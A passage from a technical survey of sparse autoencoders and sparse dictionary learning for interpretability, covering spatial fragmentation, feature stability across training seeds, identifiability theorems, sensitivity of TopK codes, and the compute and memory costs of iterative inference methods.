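They trace the problem to the objective, which adds up a separate cost for each patch. Shuffling the patches together with their codes leaves the total unchanged, so the objective does not favor a feature that covers a connected region over one that covers scattered pieces. Real activations are not independent across patches, because a patch's neighbors predict its activation better than random patches from the same image do.

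Exact inference would not remove this problem, because the usual sparse coding objective is also a sum over patches. It could worsen the fragmentation if the dictionary contains near-duplicate atoms, since a small difference between neighboring patches can make the solver switch from one duplicate to the other.

The proposed remedy, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's code into a smooth part, estimated from the neighboring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. Training penalizes differences between the smooth parts of neighboring patches. On synthetic data, Spatial-SAE improved concept recovery in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, it raised the F1 score of the best TopK feature for a labelled class from 57.5% to 65.4% of a linear probe's score. F1 penalizes both misses and false alarms. Reconstruction worsened, mainly in fine spatial detail.

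For a fixed dictionary, the spatial objective is jointly convex in the codes of all the patches, so a solver could minimize it exactly for each image. Mencattini and colleagues train an encoder instead. Exact inference might improve their method further, but it would have to minimize the new spatial objective.

### How much dictionaries differ between runs

If the features of an SAE describe the network, retraining the SAE with a different random seed should produce roughly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that it often doesn't. In SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, different seeds shared only 30% of their features. ReLU SAEs with an $\ell_1$ penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Both use one-pass encoders, so reproducibility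 seems to depend on how training enforces sparsity as well as on the quality of inference.

The features that change between runs may be less important. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the network's predictions. Unstable features mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text and have little effect individually. In their synthetic model, SAEs could reliably find the subspace of a multidimensional concept but learned different atoms within it on each run.

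Exact inference does not always determine which atoms are learned. If a concept's activations are spread evenly around a circle, rotating all its atoms by the same angle leaves the average lasso objective unchanged, so different seeds can end at different, equally good rotations.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and Flint, 2026) found that features with many close neighbors in a TopK dictionary are more likely to recur in another dictionary. This is surprising because recovery guarantees usually require well-separated atoms. Part of the effect could come from how features are matched across dictionaries, since a feature in a crowded region has more chances to match a similar atom.

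A measure of agreement between learned features needs to compare their codes as well as their dictionary atoms. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that, even with perfect reconstruction, two features can have identical atoms but never be active on the same input, or have perpendicular atoms but always be active together.

High agreement between training runs can also come from a shared starting point. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the unusually high apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, which restrict atoms to weighted averages of the data, to shared initialization and the choice of metric. In its tests, ordinary TopK SAEs converged towards each other faster during training than archetypal SAEs did.

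### What uniqueness theorems promise

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that two trained SAEs must have nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign, under these conditions:

- Both reconstruct almost every input closely.
- Each dictionary approximately preserves the length of any code whose active atoms come from the supports of two observed inputs.
- The supports vary enough that no two atoms always occur together.
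- The weights on each support vary enough.

The second condition is a weaker form of the restricted isometry property, because it ignores combinations of atoms that never occur. The remaining differences between the SAEs vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero. On Pythia-160M, however, the error was 0.15 to 0.18 for activations of unit length, so the theorem may allow the SAEs to differ considerably.

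The paper also proves that a reproducible dictionary does not guarantee reproducible codes, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while using different supports. Exact lasso inference avoids this problem when its solution is unique. The same dictionary and penalty then always give the same code, so any disagreement must come from differences between the learned dictionaries.

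Choi and colleagues cite a proof that alternating minimization can recover both the dictionary and the codes. The proof assumes a starting dictionary close to the true one, so it gives no guarantee for two runs that start from random dictionaries.

### Seed agreement with per-sample codes

Greedy inference after training gave mixed results. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* replaced SAE codes with those of orthogonal matching pursuit. It then measured the overlap between the supports from two seeds as the number of shared active features divided by the number active in either run.

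On synthetic data with random atoms, this raised the overlap from 0.49 to 0.91 for SAEs that allow negative weights. On Pythia-160M, it lowered the overlap from 0.63 to 0.40. A trained five-step encoder reached 0.997 on the same synthetic data. On Pythia, it reconstructed the activations best but reached an overlap of only 0.38, so more accurate reconstruction can come with less reproducible codes.

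Choi and colleagues measured agreement for dictionaries trained with lasso-based codes. Their method, ConSDL, runs 30 FISTA steps for each input, so the lasso codes are not fully converged. It then refits the weights of the selected atoms without the lasso penalty to remove the shrinkage. It updates the dictionary by gradient descent with the codes held fixed, so it does not use implicit differentiation. An extra penalty discourages nearly parallel atoms from being active together.

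Each method was trained with three seeds, which changed both the initial parameters and the order of the data. The table gives averages over two image models and two language models, with dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 atoms, of which about 32 to 128 are active. Atom similarity is the average cosine similarity of matched atoms, and code correlation is the average correlation of their weights. Usable atoms are neither dead nor near-duplicates.

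| Method | Atom similarity | Code correlation | Usable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% |
| MP-SAE | 0.82 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Identifiable SAE | 0.77 | 0.43 | 98% |
| ReLU SAE | 0.74 | 0.66 | 94% |
| TopK SAE | 0.73 | 0.69 | 99% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.68 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.53 | 0.51 | 100% |

ConSDL was the only method near the top on both measures of agreement. MP-SAE's atoms were almost as consistent, but its codes were much less so, so iterative inference alone does not explain ConSDL's result. ConSDL's advantage in code correlation varied by model. On GPT-2 small, it scored 0.82, against 0.75 for the best SAEs, but on Pythia-160M it scored 0.77, against 0.76 for ReLU SAEs.

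Plain lasso codes were far less reliable. With 12,288 atoms on Pythia, removing both the refitting and the extra penalty left 9,767 dead atoms and an atom similarity of 0.29. Restoring only the refitting eliminated the dead atoms and raised the similarity to 0.84, but left about 3,200 near-duplicates. On CLIP, plain codes gave an atom similarity of 0.84 without refitting, though only a quarter of the atoms were usable.

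Choi and colleagues also could not get stable results from DL-FISTA, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues had trained successfully on Gemma. Gradient descent on the dictionary cannot explain the instability, because DL-FISTA updates the dictionary by least squares. Bilevel training with plain lasso codes might face the same difficulties, especially at high penalties. On Pythia, plain codes needed twice the penalty of refitted codes to be about equally sparse, so they had more shrinkage.

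On synthetic data, ConSDL recovered both atoms and codes almost perfectly with up to 12,288 true features in 768 dimensions, using a million inputs. DL-FISTA's earlier failure at 10,000 features, with only 5,000 inputs, therefore does not reflect a general limit on per-sample methods. Across all the methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the true features at 0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for codes. Agreement is therefore a useful proxy for recovery but does not prove it, because every seed may find the same absorbing dictionary if that dictionary has the lowest objective.

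ConSDL's features were also narrower. On CLIP, a ReLU SAE had one atom for beer bottles, while ConSDL had separate ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Across the four models, 45% to 55% of the reproducible atoms in ConSDL's small dictionaries had at least two counterparts in its large ones, compared with 12% to 37% for ReLU SAEs.

Choi and colleagues interpret these narrow features as finer-grained concepts, and the lack of near-duplicates supports this interpretation. But the lasso objective can reward splitting a concept even when the parts have no separate meaning, so narrow features are not necessarily more faithful. On the text-classification tasks, ConSDL's single features did about as well as those of the best SAEs.

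### Near-ties and small changes in the input

Even with a fixed dictionary, a small change in the input can also change the code sharply. TopK SAEs are prone to this because a feature's weight jumps from zero to its full score when it enters the top $k$.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured these jumps on five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair trained on neighboring layers of a small Pythia model. Setting one active feature to zero at the first layer changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the code. Reducing a feature's weight by only 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

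In a pair of ReLU SAEs, by contrast, setting a feature to zero moved at least one other feature across the threshold in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change. A feature's weight grows continuously from zero, so one that has just become active contributes little.

Exact lasso weights also start from zero, while greedy codes can jump. In the two-atom example, moving $x$ from $(1, 0.49)$ to $(1, 0.51)$ changes which atom matching pursuit picks first, and its two-step code changes from $(1, 0.39)$ to $(0.40, 1.01)$. The exact lasso code at $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ changes only from $(0.570, 0.550)$ to $(0.555, 0.575)$. Two training runs with slightly different atoms could produce codes that differ in the same way, which may be why MP-SAE's codes were much less reproducible than its atoms.

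Refitting the weights, as ConSDL does, reduces this stability. For $x = (1, t)$, the second atom enters the lasso code at $t = 0.05$ with a weight of zero. Refitting without the penalty makes that weight jump to 0.0625 and lowers the first atom's weight from 1 to 0.9625. The jump is small here, but it grows with the penalty. Correcting the shrinkage helped ConSDL learn a reproducible dictionary on Pythia, but it also made each code discontinuous. A researcher could refit during training and use ordinary lasso codes afterwards, which are continuous but still have the shrinkage. Even continuous codes can change quickly when atoms are nearly parallel.

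Near-ties also affect comparisons between seeds. Li transferred attribution graphs, which predict how features at one layer affect those at the next, from one trained SAE pair to another. Much of the graph disappeared when each seed kept only its own selected features, and the missing part involved features just below the cutoff. Some of the apparent disagreement between TopK SAEs therefore comes from selecting different features, even when both dictionaries contain them.

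## Compute and memory costs

Exact sparse codes take a lot of computation because a solver has to run for every activation. For a dictionary of ordinary size, 100 solver steps take as much arithmetic as 100 to 200 passes through an SAE encoder, while the implicit derivative adds less than half a pass. Measured slowdowns vary far more than expected from the arithmetic, from almost none to more than 10,000-fold, because some algorithms suit GPUs much better than others.

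### Operations for one activation

For an activation with 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, and a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, an encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix with 37.7 million entries. Each entry requires a multiplication and an addition, so encoding one activation takes about 75 million operations.

A FISTA step computes the reconstruction $Dz$ and then the inner product of every atom with the residual. The inner products always take 75 million operations. The reconstruction takes another 75 million if the software treats $z$ as dense, but only 0.4 million if it uses just the 80 active atoms. More atoms may be active in early steps, which would make the saving smaller.

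The implicit gradient requires the inner products between all pairs of active atoms, which take about 30 million operations to compute. Factoring the resulting 80×80 matrix adds only 0.2 million.

| Computation | Operations | Encoder passes |
|---|---|---|
| One encoder pass | 75 million | 1 |
| One FISTA step | 75–150 million | 1–2 |
| 100 FISTA steps | 7.5–15 billion | 100–200 |
| Implicit backward solve | 30 million | 0.4 |
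| Backpropagation through 100 steps | 30 billion | 400 |

The inner solve therefore accounts for almost all the computation in bilevel training, and the implicit derivative adds at most 0.4%. The figure for backpropagation assumes dense arithmetic with four matrix products per step. Software that skips inactive atoms could reduce it considerably.

An SAE training step takes about as much arithmetic as five encoder passes, because the decoder and the gradients add four matrix products of the same size as the encoder's. Training on the lasso objective needs little computation beyond the solver, so with 100 solver steps it takes 20 to 40 times as much arithmetic as SAE training.

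Exact codes increase training compute by a smaller factor if we count the language model's compute too. Producing an activation halfway through Gemma-2-2B takes about 2 billion operations, equivalent to 26 encoder passes. Training with exact codes then takes four to seven times as much compute overall as training with a learned encoder, unless researchers store and reuse the activations. If the outer loss measures the change in the network's output, training must also run the remaining layers forwards and backwards, which adds the equivalent of about 50 encoder passes. The implicit solve is still a negligible part of the total.

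### Memory

Unrolling uses much more memory than implicit differentiation because backpropagation needs the code from every step. In 32-bit precision, one code for a dictionary of 16,384 atoms takes up 66 kilobytes, so storing the codes for 100 steps and a batch of 4,096 activations takes 27 gigabytes. With 524,288 atoms, it would take 860 gigabytes, more than any single GPU can hold.

Implicit differentiation stores only the final weights and the indices of the active atoms. With 80 active atoms, these take 640 bytes per activation, or 2.6 megabytes for the batch, regardless of the dictionary's size. The 80×80 matrices add about 105 megabytes if the software forms them all at once.

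Unrolling can use less memory. Storing every tenth code and recomputing the others reduces the peak from 27 gigabytes to about 5, but the solver has to run twice. Backpropagating through only the last ten steps takes 2.7 gigabytes and gives an approximate gradient. Methods that treat the code as constant, such as DL-FISTA, need no history. BeFOND's predecessor learned its dictionary by backpropagating through inference, and Vafaii and colleagues derived a closed-form update that avoids this.

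Sparse coding also saves memory because it has no encoder. The dictionary in this example has 38 million parameters, while an SAE with separate encoder weights has 75 million. The saving matters for the widest dictionaries. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* points out that the largest SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B have almost 5 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the language model.

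### Measured run times

In the informal test of matching-pursuit SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, training on 300 million tokens took about 24 hours on one H100 GPU, compared with about two hours for a standard SAE. Without a cap on the number of steps and an error threshold for stopping, training a matching-pursuit SAE could take more than 100 hours.

Each matching-pursuit step takes as much compute as an encoder pass, and a batch runs until its slowest input finishes. One matching-pursuit SAE used about 85 atoms per input on average but allowed up to 300 steps. Fixing the number of steps at 85 made training more than three times faster, in line with the ratio of 300 to 85, and slightly improved reconstruction.

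*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports much larger slowdowns. It ran orthogonal matching pursuit on an A10G GPU, selecting 64 atoms per input from trained dictionaries of 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions. Some of the dictionaries had atoms with only a few non-zero entries. Error is the length of the residual relative to that of the activation.

| Non-zero entries per atom | Atoms added per step | Tokens per second | Slowdown | Error | Encoder's error |
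|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (dense) | 1 | 207 | 10,867× | 0.279 | 0.365 |
| 200 | 1 | 542 | 3,556× | 0.331 | 0.440 |
| 200 | Several | 1,063 | 1,818× | 0.334 | 0.440 |
| 7 | 1 | 13,305 | 135× | 0.458 | 0.570 |
| 7 | 4 | 53,924 | 33× | 0.465 | 0.570 |
| 7 | 64 | 689,364 | 2.6× | 0.546 | 0.570 |

At 207 tokens per second, orthogonal matching pursuit would take 67 hours to encode 50 million tokens. Selecting 64 atoms from a dense dictionary takes only about 70 times as much arithmetic as an encoder pass, so most of the slowdown comes from using the GPU inefficiently. An encoder processes a whole batch with one large matrix multiplication, whereas orthogonal matching pursuit must refit a different small set of atoms for every input after each selection.

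Very sparse atoms take less compute to compare with the residual and are easier to select in blocks. But adding all 64 atoms at once loses most of the improvement in reconstruction, because choosing one atom no longer affects which others the solver chooses.

These slowdowns do not apply to FISTA, which applies the same large matrix products to the whole batch at every step. BeFOND's inference has a similar structure, and its measured slowdown is much smaller. Vafaii and colleagues timed training on about a million tokens of Gemma activations with eight H200 GPUs, and the table gives the times in seconds.

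| Atoms | BeFOND | BatchTopK SAE | Mean-field with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 33.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 65,536 | 119.0 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| 131,072 | 234.7 | 17.9 | 19.9 |
| 524,288 | 989.3 | 70.1 | 78.3 |

BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK. Training used an average of 16 inference steps, each with two large matrix products, so inference alone should take six or seven times as much arithmetic as an SAE's training step. Much of the remaining time probably goes to solving the linear systems in the dictionary update and fitting the prior.

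The mean-field baseline, with 20 inference steps, was about as fast as the SAE, though its operation count suggests it should have been roughly eight times slower. It ran in JAX and the other methods in PyTorch, so software differences may explain its speed. Iterative inference does not have to be slow, and BeFOND's current run times are probably longer than the method requires.

### Fewer tokens, more work per token

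BeFOND matched the probing score of the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 1,300 times fewer training tokens, but it takes about 14 times as long per token. Measured by run time, the saving in computation is therefore closer to 95-fold.

Against the Matryoshka SAE that reached the same score, the saving disappears. The table extrapolates from the measured times for 524,288 atoms.

| Method | Training tokens | Estimated time on eight H200s |
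|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 6 million | 99 minutes |
| Matryoshka SAE | 50 million | 65 minutes |
| SAE at BatchTopK's speed | 8 billion | 6.5 days |

BeFOND needed an eighth as many tokens as the Matryoshka SAE to reach the same score, but took about one and a half times as long. The Matryoshka SAE may have reached that score before the end of training, in which case its time advantage is even larger.

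BeFOND's extra computation per token is easier to justify for selective intervention, where its smallest dictionary beat even the widest BatchTopK SAE. Training on 50 million tokens would take about 28 minutes for that BeFOND dictionary and 58 minutes for the SAE. Neither wider dictionaries nor more data brought the SAEs to the same performance.

The token counts also exclude preprocessing. Vafaii and colleagues computed the whitening transformation from 500 million tokens, both for BeFOND and for the SAEs they trained. A fair count of the activations used should include these tokens, although a much smaller sample would probably be enough to estimate correlations between 2,304 dimensions.

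Saving tokens is more valuable when the language model is large. Producing an activation halfway through the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 takes about 400 billion operations, and the activation has 16,384 dimensions. With 131,072 atoms, exact inference using 100 FISTA steps would take 430 to 860 billion operations, about one to two times as many as producing the activation. For Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 atoms, the ratio is four to eight. A method that learns from fewer activations could therefore save computation overall on a very large model, even if it does more work on each activation.

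### Ways to reduce the cost

The simplest way to reduce compute is to run fewer solver steps during training. Learning on the lasso objective works with approximate codes, and 30 to 40 steps have been enough in several experiments. This reduces the compute for inference to that of 30 to 80 encoder passes. Using fewer steps is riskier for objectives that need the implicit derivative, because the gradient can be badly wrong if the solver has not found the support.

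The solver can also start from an encoder's prediction. If it still runs to convergence, this changes only how long it takes. With ISTA, once the support is right, starting with a tenth of the error saves about 8 steps if each step removes 25% of the remaining error, and about 460 if each removes only 0.5%, as can happen with nearly parallel atoms. The researcher has to train and store an encoder, and the benefit is smallest on unfamiliar inputs, where the encoder's prediction may be poor.

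Hybrid inference saves more by stopping after a few corrective steps. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (Fujita, 2026) tested this on small images with a two-layer sparse coding model. On one CPU thread, the encoder alone took about 0.03 milliseconds per image. Adding one ISTA step raised this to 0.07–0.08 milliseconds, and adding seven raised it to 0.33–0.37 milliseconds. Running ISTA for 100 steps took several milliseconds.

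One corrective step gave better reconstructions and a lower sparse coding loss than the encoder alone, and most of the improvement came within the first few steps. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, going from one step to seven lowered the loss only from 5.50 to 5.45. Making the encoder deeper improved the codes less reliably.

Fujita trained a separate dictionary with each method, so these differences reflect both better codes and better dictionaries. The main dictionaries were also not overcomplete, which makes inference easier than in a typical language-model dictionary. More importantly, a hybrid code is not exact. Two encoders can lead to different codes for the same input and dictionary, and a few steps may not correct a prediction that is far off.

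Screening reduces the work per step without changing the solution. It uses the fact that every inactive atom with an inner product strictly below the limit $\lambda_1$ can be left out. Let $\theta$ be a slightly shrunken version of the current residual, chosen so that no atom's inner product with it exceeds $\lambda_1$ in absolute value, and let $G$ be the duality gap at that point. The exact residual lies within $\sqrt{2G}$ of $\theta$, so a unit-length atom must have zero weight in the exact code if

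$$|d_j^\top\theta| + \sqrt{2G} < \lambda_1 .$$

In the two-atom example with $x = d_1$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, the second atom has an inner product of 0.06 with the exact residual. The solver can discard it once the gap falls below about 0.0008. The solver cannot discard any atom while the gap is above 0.005, so screening does not help at the start.

If screening left 1,000 of the 16,384 atoms, a step would take about 5 million operations instead of 75 million. But screening keeps different atoms for each input, so the batch can no longer share one large matrix product. This could cancel much of the saving on a GPU.

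Storing the inner products between all pairs of atoms involves a similar tradeoff. With 16,384 atoms, a FISTA step could then combine the 80 relevant columns of this table in about 2.6 million operations. The table would take up 1.1 gigabytes, compared with 1.1 terabytes for 524,288 atoms. Because training changes the dictionary, the table has to be recomputed for every batch, which adds the equivalent of about four encoder passes per activation for a batch of 4,096. Reading the columns would be another bottleneck, since 100 steps on such a batch involve about 2 terabytes of memory traffic.

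*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* uses sampled activations as atoms, so it needs no gradient training. It takes about 1% as long to train as an SAE, which for GPT-2 means minutes instead of hours.

Each atom is also labelled with the text and token that produced it, so researchers can compare dictionaries from different models by counting the labelled tokens they share. This comparison is not possible with atoms learned by gradient descent.

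ITDA has other drawbacks besides its poorer reconstruction on Gemma-2. Its atoms are copied from activations, which usually contain several concepts at once, so the atoms do too. For example, ITDA could store the activation for a husky as a single atom that mixes "dog" and "husky", and no later step would separate them. The savings are also limited to training, because encoding new text still requires one matching-pursuit step for each atom in the code.
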